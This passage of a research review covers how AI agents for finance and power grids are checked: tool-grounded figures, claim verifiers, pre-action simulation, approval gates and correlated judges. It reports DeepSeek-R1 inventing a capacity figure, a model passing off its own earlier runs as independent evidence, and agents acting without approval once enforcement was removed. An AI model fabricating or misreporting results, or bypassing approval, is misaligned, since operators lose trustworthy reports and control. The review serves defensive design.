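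Even so, the best configuration missed about one question in eleven. Some errors came from the names of fiscal years, since the same twelve months can be fiscal 2024 at one company and fiscal 2025 at another. A tag can include the exact dates, but the agent still has to request the right dates and the right concept. If it requested the wrong category of debt, as in the ExxonMobil example, it would get a correctly tagged figure that didn't answer the question.

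*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* cautions that an agent may do better with XBRL than with ordinary web pages simply because the search finds the right item more often, even if the tags don't improve the model's understanding. If so, a company that only improved its search might get much of the same gain.

The tags can also be wrong or hard to compare. Companies may create their own tags when the standard list doesn't suit them. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) notes that these custom tags, and differences in how companies map items to tags, can make extracted values differ from the filing. *FinAuditing* (2025) built its tests from 218 filings with faulty tagging, using only the nine most common types of error.

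### Leaving the calculation to a program

For simple arithmetic, the model writes an expression and a calculator or a short program evaluates it. This prevents arithmetic errors but not errors in the inputs. *FinFIRST* therefore gives agents a tool for running Python code but requires every input number to come from a source the agent has retrieved.

Grid studies need far more computation. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that leaves the calculations to a solver. The software stores each result in a fixed format with named fields, and the model is supposed to take every number it reports from those fields.

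The software checks each result before the model interprets it. It checks that the solver converged, meaning that its successive approximations settled on a solution, and that power in and power out balance to within a tolerance equivalent to about 0.01 MW on the usual scale for these networks. It also compares voltages and line loadings with their limits. If a check fails, the agent can change the solver's settings, try another algorithm or ask the user for clarification.

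Every model that Jin and colleagues tested succeeded every time at finding the cheapest way to run a 118-bus network within its limits. The models' results differed when they had to decide what to examine. Asked for the five most critical lines and the worst overload that an outage would cause, five of six models gave 137% for the overload, but GPT-5 Mini chose a slightly different set of lines and gave 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to show which was right, although they could have found the worst overload by running every single-line outage through the solver.

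In a sample run on the same network, the agent noticed a problem but continued its analysis anyway. The solver reported convergence, but the summary listed 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation, a gap more than 37,000 times the stated tolerance. The agent flagged the gap and advised the user to verify the data. It then studied 186 outages on the same basis and reported no overloads, whereas the other test had found 137%. The gap may have been a bookkeeping error, since the summary counted 53 generators in a network that has 54. The software should have blocked the outage study until someone had found the cause.

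### The 127 MW answer and three defenses

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a separate system with almost the same name, which assesses requests to connect new power plants or large loads to a grid. The model can make up to five successive rounds of calls to eleven tools, which run increasingly detailed studies. The studies first cover the grid in normal operation, then the loss of each piece of equipment and, for some plants, fast disturbances. A program called the violation inspector compares the results of the first two studies with voltage and loading limits. These programs determine whether a connection is approved or rejected, and the model only explains the result.

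One tool finds the most power a bus can accept. It runs a full study at the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that contains the limit, and repeats. For a range of 0 to 500 MW, eight or nine studies narrow the limit to within 1 MW. This method assumes that if a bus can't take a given amount of power, it can't take more. If the results contradict this assumption, the tool scans the range at intervals instead and reports the highest level that passed.

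None of this helps if the model doesn't call the tool. When asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of the 118-bus network, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without calling any tool. The capacity search gave a limit of 3.9 MW, so the model's answer was about 33 times too high.

Shamseldein responded with three defenses. The simplest is to instruct the model not to give specific values for parts of the grid unless the values came from a tool in the current conversation or from a published standard. These instructions apply to every question, but the model can fail to follow them.

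Forced routing lets a program, rather than the model, decide when to run a capacity search. Before the model receives a message, the program checks it for questions about capacity at a named bus or about which bus has the most capacity. When it recognizes one, it runs the search itself or asks the user for any missing detail. Shamseldein classes this defense as bypass-proof, and the model can't skip a search that has already run. But the program can miss a question in unfamiliar wording, which then goes to the model as usual, and the routing covers only questions about capacity.

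The last defense scans the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW", ignoring numbers near phrases such as the name of a standard. If it finds a suspicious number and the model has called no analytical tool since the user's message, it adds a warning and suggests running a simulation, but leaves the number in the answer. The scan can also miss unusual phrasing, such as "a little over a hundred megawatts". A larger gap is that one call to an analytical tool exempts the whole answer, so a model could run a power-flow study, ignore the result and invent a capacity limit without triggering a warning.

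Shamseldein tested the routing and the scan by switching both off. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered eight capacity questions, and DeepSeek-V3 also answered two others. Both models called the capacity search every time, and neither gave an invented number that the scan's patterns could detect. The result was the same with both defenses on.

This small test doesn't show that either defense works, because there were no invented answers for them to stop. Nor does it show that they are unnecessary, since a model that invented its answer 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting through eight questions without doing so (0.7⁸). The instructions may have prevented some inventions, but every run included them, so there was no comparison. The only measurable benefit was that DeepSeek-R1's average time per question fell from 94 seconds to 28.

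The models were also old, since DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had both been available for over a year when Shamseldein ran the tests in February 2026. The 127 MW answer shows that a model with the right tool can fail to use it, but it is poor evidence of how often a current model would fail this way.

### Can a number from a tool be a hallucination?

Jin and colleagues argue that GridMind can't fabricate numbers because every figure it reports comes from a validated tool. More generally, taking numbers from tools is supposed to prevent an agent from hallucinating them. This protects the user only if the agent calls the tool and gives it the right inputs, the tool works from correct data, and the agent reports the result without changing its meaning.

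DeepSeek-R1's answer about bus 14 failed because the model didn't make the tool call. Shamseldein also saw models invent details in reply to follow-up questions instead of looking up the stored results. Software can guard against missing calls fairly well, because the log records whether a call took place.

Choosing the right inputs is harder. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 where to place one to three small generators on a local network to reduce power losses and keep voltages steady. Unaided, it found the best layout in 20% of 40 cases. In other runs, it could send ten candidate layouts to a solver. It found the best layout in 42.5% of cases when it had to propose all ten at once, and in 70% when it proposed two at a time and saw the results before proposing more. A simple placement rule with the same solver found it in 55%. In the 30% of cases that GPT-5.4 missed when proposing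 two at a time, it never submitted the best layout, so its recommendation was wrong even if the solver's figures were correct.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a search for dangerous outages. Agents had to name the 20 worst of 1,035 possible pairs of line failures, and could run only 80 pairs through the solver. GPT-5.5 used all 80 runs and submitted only pairs it had tested, but it found 30% of the worst pairs on average, while a rule that tested the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. GPT-5.5 had a tool that would have ranked the pairs this way. The test used a simplified grid model that ignored voltage, so the percentages may not carry over to real studies.

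Every figure in GPT-5.5's list was supported, but a claim that the list contained the worst cases would not have been. Mylonas and colleagues call an unsupported conclusion that an unsafe situation is secure "false-safe". Such a conclusion is a hallucination even if every number in the report came from the solver.

Better tool design can prevent some bad inputs. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes 36 simulation tools that check each request against a declared format, label results with their units, and return hints such as "load the circuit first" when the model calls them in the wrong order. For three common jobs, the model only picks a routine, and ordinary code runs the steps. These measures stop the model from skipping a step or sending text where a number belongs, but not from sending a plausible but wrong input, such as the load forecast for the wrong evening.

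The data behind the tool can be wrong too. Rojas and colleagues call a tool trusted if its assumptions are explicit and engineers can check its output, but a trusted tool can still produce wrong results. In the GridMind sample run, the most heavily loaded line carried only 3.97% of its limit. That is implausibly light for a network serving 4,242 MW, and suggests that the limits in the data were placeholders. If so, a planner could not rely on the report of no overloads, even though it matched the data.

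Finally, the agent can misreport a correct result. *PowerBench* (2026), another test of agents in power systems, traced many failures to steps after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. NumTrace's binding errors are also of this kind, since the digits usually matched the filing but the description did not.

Shamseldein observed a subtler case in Grid-Mind, which saves completed studies and adds relevant ones to the model's prompt so that it can answer later questions without running them again. The model sometimes presented results from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies" that confirmed its answer. The numbers were correct and came from the solver, but a user would have taken them for independent evidence when the agent was only citing its own earlier run. A program that compared the numbers with the solver's output would not have detected this problem.

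To fix this, Shamseldein added a note telling the model that the saved results come from earlier in the current session. The model can overlook this note like any other instruction. Grid-Mind also keeps studies from previous sessions, and the note would be false for those. A more reliable fix would be to store the date and conversation with each result and have ordinary software print them beside the number.

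## Checking a claim or an action before it takes effect

Even with good records and tools, an agent can use the wrong number or misdescribe the right one, so many systems check the agent's output before using it. A claim check is separate from the writing of the answer and determines whether the system releases a claim. Similar checks determine whether a trade, a payment or a switching command may go ahead.

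### The two errors a check can make

A check makes a false acceptance when it lets a wrong claim through, and a false rejection when it blocks a correct one. A figure for one error means little without a figure for the other, because a check can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting all claims, or every false rejection by accepting them all.

Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong claims but also blocks 5% of correct ones. It stops 45 wrong claims, lets 5 through and blocks about 48 correct claims, so roughly half of its rejections are mistakes. If a better agent makes only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, the same check stops 9 of them and blocks about 50 correct claims. As an agent improves, a larger share of the check's rejections are false alarms, which someone has to resolve.

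Many checks also have a third verdict for claims they can't settle. These claims go back to the agent or on to a person, so a check that often reaches this verdict may be safe but doesn't save much work.

### FinGround: splitting an answer into claims

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a check for answers about company filings. After retrieval, a language model splits the draft answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. It then sorts the claims into six types, which determine how the software tests them.

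| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Total revenue was $42.3 billion | Match the value against a table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue declined in Q3 2024 | Compare the period |
| Entity-attribute | The CFO is Jane Smith | Match the name to the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% over the year | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | A rule requires this disclosure | Look up the rule |
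| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

Computational claims take the most work to check because the filing may not state the figure anywhere. FinGround picks the formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs from table cells and recalculates the figure. It accepts the claim if the claimed and recalculated figures agree to within 0.5%, to allow for rounding. That tolerance is wide for large sums, since 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million.

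FinGround then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If a claim is contradicted or unverifiable, it searches again and rewrites only the faulty part of the answer, citing the table row and column. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer. In one case it replaced a gross margin of 42.3% for Apple with the 45.2% in the table. Of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. In one of these, FinGround changed a company's operating margin improvement from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1.

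Guo and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions about financial reports. The first three columns below give the percentage of claims that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with basic retrieval | 34.7 | 31.5 | 43.8 | 63.9 |
| FActScore, a general claim checker | 25.3 | 22.7 | 32.4 | 66.2 |
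| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 18.6 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 71.9 |
| FinGround | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 71.2 |

FinGround cut the average hallucination rate by 78% compared with GPT-4o reasoning step by step, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy figures are a little inconsistent, because FinGround's reported overall accuracy is 71.2%, while a simple average of its scores on the three sets of questions is 73.8%. FinGround gained between one and three points on each set. Even with the higher average, its overall gain is about two points.

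Hallucination rates and accuracy can move separately because removing an unsupported claim doesn't supply the right answer. Some unsupported claims were also probably true, as with many of GPT-6 Astra's in AgenticFinBench. When Guo and colleagues switched off the rewriting, hallucination rates stayed the same but overall accuracy fell to 63.8%. FinGround therefore suits a firm that needs a source for every statement in a file, but it does much less for one that mainly wants more correct answers.

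When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same retrieved evidence as FinGround, its hallucination rate on FinQA fell from 18.6% to 11.3%. FinGround's rate was 3.6%, so better retrieval accounts for about half of the original 15-point gap between the two systems, and checking and rewriting account for the rest. Removing the six claim types roughly doubled hallucination rates.

A small model trained on GPT-4o's judgments detects errors. On 1,200 answers that financial experts had labeled claim by claim, it caught 90.2% of hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the correct ones, it caught only 71.4%. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person verify every number when small errors matter.

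Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot with 24 analysts at one financial firm, covering 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Analysts overruled 6.1% of the system's flags or verdicts as false alarms and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. About 15 of the 27 were computational claims whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages. Guo and colleagues give a miss rate of 3.8% without stating what they divided by, but 27 is 1.5% of 1,847. The count is a minimum, because it includes only the errors that analysts noticed. The analysts' opinions are more informative. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, and they most valued explanations that showed the source's figure next to the answer's.

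The models in these tests are now old. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote the labeled answers, and the detector was based on Llama 3. Current models have lower error rates and make different mistakes, such as the errors in NumTrace where the number is right but the account is wrong. A 78% reduction on GPT-4o's answers therefore poorly predicts how much the same check would help a 2026 agent.

### VeriFin: calculating the answer separately

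*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses a stricter method for numbers. The system works out what the answer should be without using the agent's answer, then compares the two.

In VeriFin, a language model reads the question and the relevant passages, then drafts a plan that lists the figures needed, their period and unit, and the formula. Ordinary software then tries to confirm each part of the plan. Every input must match an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit, and the software normally takes the value from that fact even if the model read a different number. The formula must come from the question, the sums that the company declares in its XBRL data, a registry of 59 metric definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. If any input or formula lacks a clear source, the system abstains.

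One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Hall and colleagues removed the total from the income statement, so a model had to calculate it. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. If a is the agent's answer in millions, the conditions are

x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, v = x₁ + x₂, |v − a| ≤ 0.5.

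The tolerance of 0.5 is half the smallest unit the filing reports. Z3, a logic solver, checks whether all the conditions can be true at once. Since 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151, an answer of $62,151 million satisfies the conditions and gets the verdict "verified".

If the agent had answered $57,467 million, the total for 2024 in the same row of the statement, VeriFin's verdict would be "violated" because the answer is $4,684 million too low. If the software could not find a tagged figure for one of the two expenses, the verdict would be "abstain".

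A calculator could handle this sum as well as the Z3 solver. Z3 is more useful for calculations with several steps, because it can identify which conditions conflict. The main protection against false acceptance is taking the inputs and formula from a source other than the agent's answer.

Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with a judge, a language model that reads an answer and its evidence and decides whether the answer is correct. On 600 answers by the model Qwen3-30B, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 correct ones.

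The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six answer-writing models, are closer to what a firm would see today.

| Test set | Correct, accepted by VeriFin | Wrong, accepted by VeriFin | Correct, rejected by VeriFin | VeriFin abstained | Wrong, accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 | 31 |

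GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 XBRLFiling questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 correct ones. The judge accepted one of the three wrong answers and rejected about 43 correct ones, an estimate based on its reported accuracy. Neither check helped much on this test because the model's answers were correct more often than the checks' verdicts.

VeriFin was much more useful on TAT-DQA, where the judge approved almost every answer, including 31 wrong ones. VeriFin rejected 13 wrong answers and abstained on the others, but it also left many correct answers undecided.

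Across all six models and three test sets, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, but the tests suited its method. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same declared sums that VeriFin reads, wrote 19 of the registry's entries for FinanceBench, and chose TAT-DQA questions that had matching XBRL evidence. VeriFin also accepted only 34 answers on FinanceBench, so even with no errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about one in ten.

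The solver's verdict can be wrong if the plan for the check is wrong. In one case, VeriFin rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it had checked the answer against facts for 2026. A wrong answer can also pass if the model that plans the check misreads the question in the same way as the agent, because the solver will then confirm a correct calculation of the wrong quantity.

VeriFin can't detect a false figure in the filing either, and it can't check a claim with no numbers, such as a statement about why sales fell. It needs tagged data and a documented formula, so it probably would have helped little with NumTrace's questions about group holdings.

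A failed check can help the agent correct its answer. When Hall and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the details of the conflict, it recovered 46.3% of rejected XBRLFiling answers on the first attempt, compared with 6.5% after a general request to try again. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough. But letting an agent retry until it passes weakens the check. If each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that one gets through in three attempts is 27% (1 − 0.9³). The designs that Rojas and colleagues recommend for power grids therefore limit the number of retries.

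### Simulating an action before releasing it

An action can be harmful even if every claim behind it is true, so a check on an action must also consider its consequences. In a power grid, software can do this by first testing the action on a model of the network. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a prototype that accepts only a few kinds of command, such as changing a generator's output or disconnecting a line. It applies the command to a copy of the current grid data and computes the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the network stays connected and every line, generator and cut in supply stays within its limits. Otherwise it blocks the command and sends a person the list of broken limits.

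Rafy tested it on a small 14-bus network, using a random command generator in place of a language model. In 500 trials weighted heavily toward unsafe commands, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. A format check released all 421, while the simulation released none. Because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe, this result shows only that the software applied its own rule correctly.

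The more useful test made the model differ from the grid. When the actual load at each bus could differ from the model's by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, it accepted 30.1%. Errors in load partly cancel out across the network, but overstated ratings make every line look safer than it is. An operator could compensate by requiring a margin below each limit, but the check would then reject more safe commands.

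The simulation also covered only one action at a time and ignored voltage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a similar shield for a grid controller that isn't a language model. The shield simulates one step ahead and rejects actions that would overload a line. A one-step simulation can't detect an action that is safe now but leaves the operator without a safe option an hour later.

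### Hard limits and separate approval

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model proposes. A firm might bar a trading agent from placing orders above a certain size or from trading securities outside an approved list. The software can enforce these rules without predicting the market, but they allow any bad trade that stays within them.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) applies four hard limits to an agent working with a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The agent can use only approved tools, and it must stop after a set number of steps. It needs an operator's approval for any action with effects outside the analysis, such as sending a notification. The software also inserts every number into the answer directly from the tool results, with its unit, variable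 and time. Inserting the numbers this way is a stronger safeguard than Grid-Mind's scan, which only added a warning.

These rules held in all 1,416 test runs across four language models and added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the software that enforced the rules, the agent carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. The agent could not have obtained approval because the approval step had also been removed, but the result shows that the model did not stop on its own. Without the software, only 39.2% of its answers had numbers that the tool results supported.

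An agent can follow the rules and still fail its task. The main model completed 93.7% of its tasks and failed the rest, about one in sixteen, without breaking any of the four rules.

Financial firms have long had one person prepare a payment or other sensitive transaction and another approve it. Banks call this maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. For example, one employee enters the amount and the recipient's account, and a colleague checks them against the invoice before releasing the money. The payment system enforces the rule by preventing the same person from doing both.

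An agent that prepares a payment shouldn't be able to approve it, either directly or through another agent it controls. The approval also has to apply to one exact transaction, or the agent could change the amount afterward. Mylonas and colleagues do this in their grid system with a single-use approval code tied to the operator, the session, the tool and its inputs. The approver needs to see the invoice as well as the agent's summary, because if the agent got the account number wrong, the summary and the payment would both show the same wrong number. The approver can still miss an error, so a second signature doesn't guarantee that the payment is correct.

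Designers also have to decide what happens after a rejection. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the conditions in which an agent may operate, monitoring whether those conditions still hold, and switching to a safe fallback when they don't. For a payment, the fallback can be to wait. On a grid with an overloaded line, waiting may be dangerous, so the fallback might be a conventional controller or an operator who can act quickly.

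### When a second check helps

Two checks are independent if knowing that the first missed an error makes it no more or less likely that the second will miss it. The chance that both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors (10% × 10%) get past both, or 10 out of 1,000 wrong claims. If the second check instead misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, 6% (10% × 60%) get past both, or 60 out of 1,000. Testing each check separately would not reveal this difference, because each misses 10% of errors in both cases.

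A model rechecking its own work is often the weakest second check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a 2026 paper, cites Tsui (2025), who found that an average of 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its self-check across 14 open models. The models could catch the same errors when someone else supplied them. Repeated self-checking also has limits, because the errors that remain after each round are the ones the model is worst at detecting.

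Using a different model helps, but different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. This figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, unlike the 60% in the example above. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

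A language-model judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, since a judge can't recognize the correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward another, which is close to what a claim check does. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

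k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those that human annotators disagreed on most. Several of the judges were also old models. But the panel had a similar problem on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

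*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, another 2026 paper, gives more encouraging figures for newer models. On average, the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If the overlap is the number of errors both judges made divided by the number at least one made, and both make equally many errors, the second judge repeats about 28% to 34% of the first's errors. Requiring the two to agree would then catch about two-thirds of the first judge's errors, though the disagreements would still need settling. The three models also judged differently. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

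It is hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked missed 5.2% together. A set of fixed rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have helped because it was better at finding errors. The study was small, and Song, its only author, had to exclude one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

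### Voting and debate among agents

A system can ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer, instead of having one model check another. In a debate, the agents also read one another's answers and may change their own before the vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of the two steps on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone produced most of the improvement usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model of debate, each agent's belief in the correct answer can rise or fall during a round, but on average it stays the same. Debate can therefore bring agents into agreement without making the agreed answer more likely to be right. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how agents update their beliefs. Choi and colleagues got better results when they steered the updates toward corrections.

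A majority of agents can also override a correct minority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, a 2025 study of logic puzzles, found that when agents started in an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected themselves in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority nearly always stayed with it. Debate in this study mostly preserved the majority's initial answer, so a firm that wants independent answers should record each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

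Voting reduces errors, but by less than it would if the errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI-written software, describes two studies. In one, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent, and the gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

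Voting also can't correct an error when every model gets the question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a 2026 study of 67 models, found that this happened on some open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, but on almost no multiple-choice questions. If all the models get the same 5% of questions wrong, even a perfect method of choosing among their answers can't exceed 95% accuracy. The correlations between pairs of models underestimated how often all of them failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so a bank that measured only pairs could be far too optimistic about a large panel.

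Checks that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different cases. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect a solver that recalculates a total, and a language model can detect that a memo omits an important condition that no formula covers. But two very different methods can still fail together if they use the same inputs. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a grid check can approve unsafe requests when it shares the agent's corrupted data. In finance, this can happen by accident when a check reads the same outdated database as the agent and confirms an outdated credit rating.

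A firm can't work out how much protection two checks provide together from their separate miss rates. It has to run both on the same set of known errors and count how many get past both. If each check misses about 10%, a set of 100 errors is too small, because independent checks would both miss only one on average. With 1,000 errors, the firm could easily distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 6%.

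## When an agent should decline to answer or ask a question

The checks described so far apply to what an agent has already written or proposed. An agent can also prevent an error earlier by saying it can't answer or by asking what the user meant.

Whether an agent should decline to answer or ask a question depends on what it is missing. Suppose an analyst asks for a private company's 2025 revenue and none of the agent's records contain it. Rewording the question won't produce the figure, so the agent should abstain (decline to answer because it lacks support) and say where it looked. Now suppose the analyst asks for "last year's revenue" at a company whose fiscal year ends in June. The agent may have both the fiscal-year and calendar-year figures but not know which one the analyst wants, so it should ask.

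### Why models guess

Models can answer "I don't know," but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that they often guess instead because of how developers train and test them.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other examples as it can with spelling. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after initial training is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

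Later training is supposed to reduce such errors, but most tests reward them. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer containing factual errors.

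Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how ranking by accuracy can favor a model that guesses more. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first comparison because it declined more often.

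This shows convincingly that accuracy scores favor guessing, but neither paper measures how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers chasing those scores. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting to not knowing.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it must be and what a mistake will cost. With a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3, the figure used in the 2026 paper.)

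The formula makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the target. If that chance is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 at the 75% target and 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 at the 90% target. The agent should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

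A firm can also set the confidence target by how much time answers save or waste. If a correct answer saves an analyst 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, a mistake wastes nine times as much time as a correct answer saves, so the agent should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. This assumes that declining wastes no time. If each refusal also wastes 10 minutes, the target falls to 80%.

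The scheme has some weaknesses, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. This matters less for a firm's own agent, because the firm can put the target in the agent's standing instructions. A bigger problem is that the scheme penalizes all wrong answers equally, whether the agent makes a small rounding error or reports another company's debt. It also doesn't allow for a hedged answer that is useful and honest about its uncertainty.

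Models don't always follow the target. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Training a model to follow the target is harder than it looks from the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues in which the trained model behaved almost identically at every target. Other researchers had argued that a single model might lack the capacity for every level of caution. The paper instead attributes the problem to something more mundane, the training arithmetic.

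The training method has the model answer each question several times, then scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose three of four responses decline and earn 0, while one is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the wrong response scores −1.73. Raising the penalty to 9 makes both its gap from the average and the spread nine times as large, so the score is still −1.73. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model received almost no signal that mistakes mattered more at higher targets.

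He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, so that the huge penalties there would not outweigh everything else. Their 4-billion-parameter model then responded to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

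So it missed the 90% target by nine points on average, but results varied widely by subject. On school-level mathematics, the model met every target tested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, even a larger 30-billion-parameter version fell short by an average of 37 percentage points across the targets. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model little basis for telling which questions it can answer. Both models are small by current standards, but a finance agent that answers from memory would be answering the kind of question on which the method did worst.

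### Calibration and coverage

All of this depends on a usable estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The hypothetical results below, for 1,000 answers, show a system that is overconfident at every confidence level.

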